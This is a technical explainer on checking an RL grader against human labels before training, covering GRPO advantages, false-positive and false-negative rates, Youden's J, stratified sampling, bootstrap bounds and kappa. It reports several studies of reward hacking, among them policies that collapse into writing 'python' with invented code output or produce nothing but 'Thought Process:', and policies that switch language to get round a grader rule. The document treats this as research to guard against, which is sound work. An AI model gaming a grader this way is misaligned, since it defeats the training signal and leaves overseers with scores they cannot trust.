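# Validating an automated grader against human labels before training on it: strata, bootstrap bounds and the decision to start

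## What a grader does in training and why it is checked first

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and an update to the model's parameters makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. People cannot score outputs as fast as training produces them, so most scores come from a grader, which is a program or another language model that reads an output and returns a number. Researchers also call graders verifiers, judges or reward models. Validating a grader means comparing its verdicts with those of people on a sample of outputs. The comparison matters most before training begins, because a wrong verdict during training changes what the model writes next.

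### One training step

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training library, credits it to the DeepSeekMath paper by Zhihong Shao and colleagues. Each step begins with a prompt, such as a question about a drug interaction. The model being trained, usually called the policy, answers it several times, with enough random sampling that the answers differ. Each answer is called a rollout. Eight rollouts per prompt is typical. The training library Swift uses eight in its worked example, and Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, sampled eight for each of 32 prompts at every step. Although their experiments were small, a single run of 300 steps produced 76,800 rollouts.

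The grader then scores all eight. With a pass/fail grader each score r is 1 or 0, and the method turns it into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the eight scores) / (standard deviation of the eight scores + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three answers pass and five fail. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each passing answer has an advantage of +1.29 and each failing one −0.77. The update raises the probability of the words in the first three answers and lowers it for the other five. Training then moves on to new prompts and repeats the cycle.

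This arithmetic does not depend on whether an answer is correct. If one of the three passing answers recommends a dangerous dose and the grader misses it, that answer earns the same +1.29 as the two good ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, states that the method amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

When all eight scores for a prompt are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. This can happen for most of a training run. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain allow-or-block decisions, using a grader that checked only the decision word. Almost every rollout had the right word, and 137 of the 150 steps carried no learning signal.

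### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is an answer checker, which extracts the final answer from an output and compares it with a key. For programs, the grader is usually a set of unit tests that run the code and check the results. Both are fast and repeatable, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that graders written in code are brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. A checker that compares strings will mark "0.5" wrong if the key has "1/2".

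Open-ended outputs, such as medical advice, need a grader that can interpret text. A prompted model is a general language model given instructions for judging. A rubric grader breaks the judgement into criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as the sum of the criterion scores, each multiplied by a weight. An answer that names the right drug (weight 3) and advises when to see a doctor (weight 1) but omits the maximum dose (weight 2) would score 4 out of 6. A trained reward model has no written criteria. Developers fit it to many human comparisons between pairs of outputs, and it returns a single number. Developers also mix these types. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a feature the company is retiring, describes a formula for combining several graders into one score.

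Language-model graders can fail in stranger ways than string-matching graders. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which such graders approved a response containing only a colon.

### Good enough for a benchmark, unfit for training

On a benchmark, models produce their outputs before the grader scores them. Most benchmark users can tolerate a grader that wrongly passes one output in a hundred, because the reported score is about one point too high and, if the grader errs equally often on every model, the ranking of the models hardly changes.

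During training, the grades change what the policy outputs. Suppose the grader wrongly passes one output in every hundred because it opens with a particular phrase. Each time the policy writes that phrase in a group where other answers fail, the update makes the phrase more likely. The grader's error rate rises even though the grader stays the same, because the policy produces more of the outputs it misgrades. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to pass outputs with stock openings of this sort, and by the end 94.26% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". OpenAI calls this grader hacking, and it can be recognized when a model scores well with the grader but badly with human experts. Some errors are much less dangerous, mainly those the policy cannot learn to trigger.

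A fixed test set can also make a grader look better than it is if the outputs in it differ from those the grader will score in training. One grader in the survey, working without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. This was measured outside reinforcement learning, so it does not prove that graders decline in the same way during training, but it is a good reason to distrust an error rate measured on another model's outputs. A grader can also be accurate on a fixed set without distinguishing usefully between candidates. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with strong test-set accuracy gave nearly the same score to every candidate in each group examined.

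One reason to check a grader before training is that the check takes little work. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) studies software agents that must follow written rules, with a program that grades their compliance. It recommends running the untrained model's rollouts through that program before any training. On the study's own rules, this test exposed several legitimate actions that the program refused. Training had used the rules unchanged, and of the 71 training rollouts that completed the task but were counted as violations, 26 were refusals of this kind.

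### The terms of the test

The reference label is the human verdict on an output after the labellers have settled any disagreement. The agreement rate is the share of outputs on which the grader matches the reference label. It doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. A false positive is an output that people fail and the grader passes, and a false negative is one that people pass and the grader fails. The false-positive rate is a share of the outputs that people fail, and the false-negative rate is a share of those they pass. If people fail 40 outputs out of 100 and the grader passes 4 of those, the false-positive rate is 10%. If the grader also fails 3 of the 60 that people pass, the false-negative rate is 5% and the agreement rate is 93%.

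A stratum is a group of outputs, defined in advance, for which agreement is measured separately. Its weight is the share of all outputs that it represents.

Because people label only a sample, the agreement rate they observe differs by chance from the true rate, which is what they would find if they labelled everything. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, computed by a method that would capture it in 95% of repeated samples. Only the low end matters when deciding whether to start training, because the risk is that the grader is worse than the sample suggests. The decision therefore uses a one-sided lower bound, computed so that it would lie at or below the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

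When the sample is small, the lower bound on a grader's agreement rate falls well below the observed rate. Suppose a grader agrees with people on 18 of 20 outputs, or 90%. A grader with a true agreement rate of 80% would do at least as well about one time in five, and one with a true rate of 75% about one time in eleven. The exact binomial lower bound is roughly 72%. With 180 agreements in 200, the observed rate is still 90%, but the lower bound rises to about 86%.

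A gate is a rule that specifies which bounds must meet which thresholds before training may start. It is written before anyone sees the labels, so that nobody is tempted to choose a threshold because the grader meets it. Published gates often ignore the bounds. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a language-model judge for measurement and committed in advance to at least 90% agreement with hand-checked labels. The judge passed with 96.0% agreement on 50 citations, with an interval of 86.5% to 98.9%. It would have failed if the rule had required the lower bound to reach 90%. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) also applied its limits to the observed figures, which came from two sets of only 30 items.

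### The procedure in outline

1. Choose the measure. The team decides whether agreement, the two error rates or some other statistic will represent the grader's quality.
2. Sample and stratify. The policy produces outputs for the prompts it will train on, and the team divides them into strata.
3. Label. People judge a random sample from each stratum without seeing the grader's verdicts.
4. Compute the bounds. For each stratum the team finds a lower bound by bootstrap, which means recomputing the statistic on many samples drawn with replacement from the labelled data.
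5. Decide. The team compares the bounds with the gate, then starts training, repairs the grader or collects more labels.
6. Recheck. While training runs, people label fresh outputs, because the policy no longer writes what it wrote at the start.

The methods used to validate a grader come from older fields. Survey statisticians developed methods for sampling by strata and weighting the results. The practice of comparing a cheap test with a trusted reference, and reporting its false positive and false negative rates separately, comes from medical testing. Developers of automated essay scoring have long checked machine scores against human ones, using set acceptance criteria, before relying on them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) makes the link with surveys explicit by treating evaluation as two-stage sampling: a model rates every output, people rate a subsample, and more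 of the human effort goes to the kinds of output where the model's ratings predict human ones poorly. It also notes that there is little guidance on how much human review to keep.

A literature search in early December 2026 found no published standard that combines all six steps for a grader used in training. The closest is Lee and colleagues' protocol for judges that decide whether a response is harmful. It includes checks against human labels before training, measurements during training and a stratified human audit of 200 rollouts from late in training. However, only its first rule was fixed in advance, and the labels used before training cover public benchmarks rather than the policy's own outputs.

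The closest match for the gate comes from industrial software. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for deciding whether to release a new version of a document-answering service. Before the system's judge may block a release, two people label a set of cases (100 or more for a serious decision) and resolve their disagreements, and the lower bound on the judge's agreement with the resolved labels must reach a stated minimum. Changing the judge model voids the result. Nothing is trained against this judge, so no policy adapts to it.

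Other work covers only parts of this process. The reporting protocol in Gupta and Joshi calls for measuring the grader's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and for stating the uncertainty, but it sets no threshold for going ahead. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends an automated search for wrong outputs that the grader passes. This can find a loophole that a random sample would miss, but it doesn't estimate how common errors are. Official guidance is less developed. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends validating model judges against human judgements on a representative sample. It covers only evaluation, where a sample can stay representative. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes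 consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### The worked example

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A team plans to use a pass/fail grader to train a model to answer medical questions. The team has 20,000 outputs in four strata, and people label 200 outputs from each stratum.

| Stratum | Weight | Outputs | Labelled | Outputs per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short factual answers | 50% | 10,000 | 200 | 50 |
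| B: long multi-part answers | 30% | 6,000 | 200 | 30 |
| C: refusals and hedged answers | 15% | 3,000 | 200 | 15 |
| D: outputs of a pilot run against this grader | 5% | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

The outputs in stratum D come from a short pilot training run, which the team does to see what the grader rewards. The team discards the run afterward. These outputs are few, but they are the best available hint of where full training would lead. A single overall agreement figure could hide poor agreement on them. If the grader agreed with people on 96% of outputs in A, B and C but only 40% in D, the weighted average would still be 93.2%.

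The team uses equal samples for the same reason. If it spread its 800 labels in proportion to the weights, D would receive only 40. At 90% agreement, 40 labels give a lower bound of about 79%, compared with 86% for 200 labels. *SciIntBench* (2026), a real test of whether models respect research-integrity norms, used a similar design in which three annotators labelled 200 responses from each of five prompt styles. Agreement between the judges and the annotators varied by style and was lowest for prompts with a disguised purpose.

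The 200 outputs in each stratum come from 200 different prompts because answers to the same prompt tend to share difficulties. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's failures across eight rollouts of the same prompt, though some of that may reflect how hard the prompt was. Eight labels on one prompt therefore provide much less information than eight labels on different prompts. *CogEvol* (2026), which checked a reward for generated teaching pages against human ratings, used 128 rated pages from only eight prompts.

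## How different grader errors change what training produces

A grader that disagrees with people on 7% of outputs may slow training a little or ruin it, depending on which outputs it gets wrong. The easiest grader to analyse makes its mistakes at random. It passes a fixed share of bad outputs and fails a fixed share of good ones, regardless of their other features.

### Random errors and Youden's J

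Write r* for the true reward, which is 1 if people would pass an output and 0 if they would fail it. A bad output earns a reward of 1 with a probability equal to the false-positive rate (FPR). A good output earns it with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate. One formula covers both cases:

expected reward = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × r*

Statisticians call the part in brackets Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that tosses a coin. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 5%, J is 0.85, because good outputs score 0.95 on average and bad ones score 0.10.

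GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share g of the group is good, the expected mean is FPR + J × g, and the subtraction leaves J × (r* − g). The separate FPR term cancels because it is the same for every output, so the result is J times the signal from a perfect grader. In a group of eight with three good answers, a perfect grader would leave +0.625 for each good answer and −0.375 for each bad one. The grader with J = 0.85 leaves +0.53 and −0.32 on average.

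Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this slightly, because errors also change the spread of the scores. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the large-group result that the average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the grader's verdicts. With three good answers in eight, that gap is about 2.1 for a perfect grader and 1.7 when J is 0.85. Since σ is always positive, the sign of J determines which outputs gain.

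Rad and colleagues use this to predict the course of training. They follow p, the probability that the policy gives a bad answer to a prompt. In the simplest version of their model, with η standing for the learning rate,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

When J is above 0, p falls towards zero and the policy learns. When J is 0, nothing pushes p either way. When J is below 0, p climbs towards 1 and training makes the policy worse. The last two factors make learning fastest on prompts of middling difficulty and stop it on prompts the policy never gets right. In this model, a low but positive J slows training without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that at J = 0.5 a run needs about twice as many steps.

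They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the unit tests as correct and reversed some of their verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
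| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change at J = 0 appears as predicted. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would catch up with the clean one. They also had no KL penalty, which is commonly added to keep the policy near its starting behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty p settles at a level above zero that depends on J, so random errors then lower the final accuracy too.

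The two rows at J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, which is the evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J. The same error model suggests a reason. On a prompt that the policy answers correctly one time in eight, with eight rollouts in each group, the average gap in advantage between good and bad answers is about 0.75 if every error is a false negative and 0.60 if every error is a false positive. The gap is smaller with false positives because the wrongly rewarded answers outnumber the correct ones on such a prompt. On a prompt the policy gets right seven times in eight, the two figures swap. The extra harm from random false positives is therefore probably specific to hard prompts, which made up most of this experiment.

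### How much random error training tolerates

Some policies learn well even when the grader makes many errors. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with an answer checker, but reversed the verdict on every rollout for a randomly chosen share of the questions. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, the model started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards. It still reached 72.02% with 40% of questions reversed (J = 0.2), but failed to learn with 50% reversed (J = 0).

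Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, did much worse in the same study. Gupta and Joshi report that its training collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar difference between Qwen and Llama models when correct answers in the key were replaced with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems with almost the whole key corrupted, whereas Llama models scored well in training but generalized poorly.

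The Qwen results may be due more to Qwen than to the graders. Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers. Its score peaked at 70.21%, then fell as its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of room for an answer. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which random rewards raised the score of a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause, but the Qwen model may have seen the benchmark before. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so a team training a different model should not count on the same tolerance for grader errors.

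Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, asked whether the arrangement of random errors matters as well as their rate. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three unit tests each. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a whole group of rollouts. Up to a reversal rate of 20%, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0%. At 30%, the score was about 2 points lower than the clean run's. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, with an interval at 20% that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance fell steeply at reversal rates of 40% and above.

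Reversing every verdict in a group is a mild form of error. It exactly reverses every advantage in that group, but across many groups the correct majority outweighs the reversed minority. Reversing the verdicts on individual rollouts mixes up the order within each group. At a rate of 10%, this lowered Qwen3 8B's best score to 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when whole groups were reversed. Lv and colleagues had assumed that reversals of individual outputs would hardly matter. Plesner and colleagues ran only two such runs on this model, but a single run on another model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern.

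They also varied the two error rates separately. The grid gives the best validation score in each run, as a percentage.

| False-negative rate | FPR 5% | FPR 15% | FPR 30% | FPR 40% | FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.2 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| 15% | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 88.6 |
| 30% | 90.0 | 89.3 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 86.4 |
| 40% | 89.1 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| 50% | 89.6 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 84.3 | 78.1 |

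Plesner and colleagues warn against concluding that false positives are worse from a comparison of the bottom-left cell (89.6) with the top-right one (87.8). In each group, one random draw decided whether to fail everything that had passed, and another decided whether to pass everything that had failed. If only one of these changes happened, all the rollouts received the same score and the policy learned nothing from the group. If both happened, every score in the group was reversed. Swapping the two error rates leaves the chances of these events unchanged, so the design cannot show which kind of error is worse. With one seed throughout, differences of a point or two are also within ordinary variation. Scores fell clearly only where both rates were high. Even the worst cell, where J is 0, is well above the untrained model's 48.7%, partly because the reward kept an uncorrupted penalty for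 answers without a code block.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The policy peaked at 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter grader. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the grader's reward kept rising. Both graders passed more than 90% of correct code, but a larger share of the code the smaller one passed was wrong. Each grader was used in only one run, and the two differed in several ways. Still, random errors at a constant rate with a positive J would not make the reward rise while the policy got worse.

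### Errors that follow a pattern

An error is systematic when it depends on a feature of the prompt or output, such as a keyword or a format. A policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature, so systematic error rates change during training, while random error rates stay constant.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built systematic errors into a grader to see how each would affect training. The task was to compute long sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. These answers can be checked exactly, so the researchers could track the true score as well as the grader's. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for up to 500 steps, with four rollouts for each of 64 problems per step. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each trained model solved in one attempt.

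| Error built into the grader | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 85.6 | Ideal |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 87.4 | 82.2 | Delay |
| Fails 50% of right answers at random | 80.0 | 84.1 | Delay |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula marker | 93.0 | 85.2 | Delay |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right value | 54.3 | 69.2 | Plateau |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 54.3 | 64.3 | Plateau |
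| Passes anything containing "python" | 2.0 | 0.6 | Collapse |

Egashira and colleagues define the four outcomes by the true score. In an ideal run, the grader makes essentially no errors. In a delayed run, the score lags behind the ideal run's but ends up close to it. In a plateau, the score rises but stops well short of the ideal run's. In a collapse, it falls, often to nearly zero. "Delayed" is too favorable a label for the OLMo3-7B run in which the grader marked half the right answers wrong at random, since that run finished 13.5 points below the clean run.

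Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage because the policies learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the grader marked every correct answer written in English as wrong, so its false-negative rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to produce repetitive English words that the language detector misclassified. Once they had learned to get around the rule, both models improved at arithmetic.

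False positives had the opposite effect, since the policies learned to trigger them. With the grader that accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, so improvement stopped. The "python" rule was more destructive because the policy wrote imitation code followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. It was rewarded for this whether or not the number was right. The "Certainly" rule did less harm because the policy could put the word in front of a proper calculation.

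An exploitable error is a false positive whose cause the policy can learn to reproduce. Not every systematic false positive is exploitable. When the grader passed wrong answers whose length fell within a set range, the policies had trouble producing answers of that length, so the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training.

### Why a low error rate can precede collapse

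Egashira and colleagues explain the different outcomes with two quantities that a team can measure before training. The first is the trigger's frequency, the share of the policy's outputs that already contain it. The second is its conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it:

C(t) = sum of the true advantages of outputs containing t / number of outputs containing t

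Here "true" means calculated from correct verdicts. In the earlier group of three good answers (+1.29 each) and five bad ones (−0.77 each), a phrase that appears in two good answers and one bad one has a conditional advantage of (1.29 + 1.29 − 0.77)/3, or about +0.60. If the phrase appears only in bad answers, its conditional advantage is −0.77.

To test the idea, they chose 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. They trained OLMo3-7B once for each phrase, with a grader that passed any output containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

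| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Rewarding phrases that tend to accompany correct work led to a plateau. Rewarding "reason step by", a frequent phrase that tends to accompany wrong answers, led to collapse, with the model repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" also tended to accompany wrong answers, but it was rarer, and rewards for correct answers without it led the model to stop using it. These runs provide little evidence about much rarer triggers, since every phrase appeared in at least one in twenty outputs at the start of training.

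The grader that rewarded "reason step by" would have looked acceptable before training. Its initial false-positive rate works out at about 13% to 15%, based on the phrase's frequency and the model's initial accuracy. It failed no correct answers, so J was about 0.86. Training with a grader that passed half of all wrong answers at random produced a model that solved 87.4% of problems, even though that grader's J was 0.5 and, by the theory of random errors, it should have been much less safe than the grader that rewarded the phrase.

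J never became negative in the collapsing run either, because a grader that passes every good answer has J = 1 − FPR, which cannot fall below zero. The theory fails because it treats all bad outputs alike. Here a bad output always received a reward of 1 with the phrase and 0 without it, so the update favoured the phrase over everything that competed with it, including getting the sum right. GRPO can make the first steps large. If seven of eight rollouts fail and the eighth passes only because of the phrase, the eighth rollout's advantage is +2.65, about twice that of each good answer when three pass.

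A grader's initial false-positive rate is a poor guide to what training will produce. In a direct comparison, Egashira and colleagues made the grader that accepted approximate answers stricter, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right value. This halved the range of wrong answers it would pass and lowered its initial false-positive rate. But the trained models were worse, especially OLMo, probably because the new rule pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

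How reliably a trigger works also matters. When "python" earned a pass 80% of the time instead of always, training was badly delayed but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policies stopped exploiting it and training was close to ideal.

Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that destroyed the other two models did not harm it. The approximate-answer rule had only made the other two plateau, but this model collapsed under every version of it except the strictest. A team that changes its policy should therefore check the grader again.

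The main outcomes recurred with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but the errors were artificial and the task was arithmetic. Real graders can have several faults at once, and some are tied to particular prompts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measures such prompt-specific faults task by task in an existing test suite.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

The titles of two 2026 papers appear to contradict each other. Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier good enough, while Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, find that current methods cannot make up for wrong labels. They argue that earlier reports that models can learn from entirely wrong answer keys were mistaken because the keys contained correct answers. After rechecking the data, they found that models trained on truly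 wrong answers did 8% to 10% worse in mathematics than models trained on clean data. Real human mistakes in the data for a database-query task lowered performance by 5% to 12%.

Gupta and Joshi resolve the conflict by distinguishing between kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, so a prompt that was misgraded once would usually be graded correctly the next time. Zhu and Kang used the model's own wrong answers, which stayed in the answer key. Each time a question came up, the grader rewarded the same mistake, which the model was already inclined to make. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the losses grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

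"Destructive" is a strong word for this loss, which is much smaller than the drop from 85.6% to 0.6% that "python" caused in Qwen3-1.7B. If every answer in the key is wrong, the grader fails all correct answers and J cannot be above zero, so the theory of random errors would predict no learning at best. The loss is probably smaller because memorizing a wrong answer to one question does not earn rewards on other questions, while a phrase that fools the grader earns them on every question.

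The survey therefore distinguishes three cases. Random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors tend to reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect if the policy cannot trigger them at will. Exploitable false positives lead to plateaus and collapses. Within each case, the error rate and the training setup affect how much performance is lost. One study in the survey trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty but without clipping, which usually limits the size of each update. In that study, random errors reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

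The evidence for this scheme is stronger for injected errors than for natural ones, and most of it comes from mathematics and code. For graders that apply written criteria, Gupta and Joshi cite one medical experiment in which a weak judge wrongly credited criteria more often as training went on.

### What this requires of the gate

The gate should set separate limits for false positives and false negatives. Suppose people fail 40 outputs out of 100. A grader that fails seven of the good outputs and a grader that passes seven of the bad ones both agree with people 93% of the time. Their Youden's J scores are also close, at 0.88 and 0.825. The second grader may be almost as safe as the first if the seven outputs it wrongly passes have nothing in common. But if they all open with the same reassuring sentence, the policy can learn to write that sentence.

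Requiring only that J be above zero would be far too weak, since the grader that rewarded "reason step by" would have passed easily. Someone also needs to reread the false positives and look for shared features. The team can then add a suspected feature to other bad outputs and grade them again. If the verdict changes nearly every time, the trigger is reliable, which is the dangerous case in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. The team can also check whether people pass outputs with the feature less often than outputs without it. This is a rough substitute for the conditional advantage, which requires several labelled rollouts of the same prompt.

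Random sampling alone can easily miss a rare trigger. In the worked example, suppose 60 of the 6,000 long answers in stratum B contain a feature that makes the grader pass them, and all 60 are bad. A sample of 200 will contain two of them on average, and there is about a 13% chance that it will contain none. If two appear and the grader is right about everything else, its agreement rate in the stratum is 99%. The pilot run gives the team a better chance of finding the trigger. If this short training run makes the feature appear in a quarter of outputs, the 200 labels in stratum D will include about 50 examples.

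A pilot run can still be too short. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of eight biases planted in a judge. Policies never found two of them and exploited the other six, the first after 68 steps and the last after 478, so a pilot of 50 steps would have revealed none.

False negatives need their own limit because they also shape the policy's behaviour. The model trained with a grader that marked correct English answers wrong switched to Chinese and still learned arithmetic, so its accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. In the medical example, a grader that fails correct answers for being hedged would teach the policy to leave out its warnings. This fault would appear as a high false-negative rate in stratum C, which contains the refusals and hedged answers.

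## Choosing the measure of agreement

Labelling sorts the 200 outputs from each stratum into four groups. True positives are outputs that people and the grader both pass, and true negatives are outputs that both fail. The other two groups are the grader's errors. In the worked example, the team finds these counts:

| Stratum | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
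| A: short factual answers | 180 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| B: long multi-part answers | 124 | 6 | 14 | 56 |
| C: refusals and hedged answers | 54 | 6 | 10 | 130 |
| D: outputs of the pilot run | 118 | 2 | 42 | 38 |

The counts give five measures. The last, Cohen's kappa, is agreement beyond what chance would produce.

| Stratum | Agreement | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Youden's J | Cohen's kappa |
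|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 37.5% | 2.2% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| B | 90% | 20.0% | 4.6% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| C | 92% | 7.1% | 10.0% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| D | 78% | 52.5% | 1.7% | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Stratum A has the highest agreement, yet the grader passes 6 of its 16 bad answers, more than a third. Agreement is lower in stratum C, but the grader is safer there because it passes only 10 of 140 bad answers. Its weakness in C is false negatives, since it fails one good answer in ten.

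Weighted by stratum, overall agreement is 92.2% and the overall false-positive rate is 20%. To calculate the false-positive rate, the team has to weight the counts first, then divide the bad answers that pass (5.4% of all outputs) by all the bad answers (27% of all outputs). Averaging the four strata's false-positive rates by weight gives 28%, which is wrong because the strata contain different shares of bad answers.

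### Agreement and the share of good answers

Agreement combines the two error rates in proportions that depend on how many answers are good:

agreement = share good × (1 − FNR) + share bad × (1 − FPR)

In stratum A, people pass 92% of the answers, so the grader's handling of bad answers hardly affects its overall agreement rate. A program that passed every answer would agree with people 92% of the time, only three points less than the grader does. If the grader had the same error rates in stratum C, where people pass only 30% of the answers, its agreement would fall from 95% to 73%.

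Statisticians call the share of cases in a category its prevalence. Cohen's kappa is supposed to correct for the agreement that a lopsided mix produces by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In A, people pass 92% of answers and the grader passes 93%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass 85.6% of answers and both would fail 0.6%, so chance agreement is about 86.1%. Observed agreement is 95%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.861)/(1 − 0.861), or 0.64.

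Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described odd effects of the correction in two 1990 papers on "high agreement but low kappa". Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate these effects with invented tables of 100 cases. Two raters who agree on 85 cases have a kappa of 0.70 if the categories are about equally common, but only 0.32 if both raters say yes to most cases. With 90 shared yeses, no shared noes and 10 disagreements, kappa is −0.05. Kappa can also be higher for raters who differ more in how often they say yes. At 60% agreement, it is 0.13 when one rater says yes to 60 cases and the other to 70, but 0.26 when one says yes to 60 and the other to 30.

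The first paradox is common in work on language-model judges. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, reports high raw agreement on rare violations but kappas near or below zero.

Kappa can even be higher for the more dangerous grader, the one that passes more bad answers. A second grader with C's error rates would pass about 1 of the 16 bad answers in A, compared with 6 for the present grader, and fail about 18 of the 184 good ones, compared with 4. J would rise from 0.60 to 0.83, but kappa would fall from 0.64 to 0.56.

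Statisticians have proposed several replacements. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which stays close to raw agreement when one category dominates. It is a poor choice here because it puts stratum A (0.94) ahead of C (0.87), just as raw agreement does. The prevalence-adjusted kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so it always ranks graders in the same order as raw agreement. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on positive and negative cases separately. This is more useful for training, and with human labels as the reference it leads to the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates.

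### Comparing a grader with a second person

Kappa is most useful for checking whether a grader agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. An error rate makes little sense between two human labellers, because neither is the reference. If the team computes kappa for the human-human and grader-human pairs on the same outputs, differences in prevalence mostly drop out. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, made this comparison on 200 verdicts, each on a single marking criterion. The two human reviewers agreed on 94.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.82. The model judge agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64). Most of the judge's errors were false positives, which the paper considers the better direction of bias for a benchmark that ranks models, but it is the worse direction for training.

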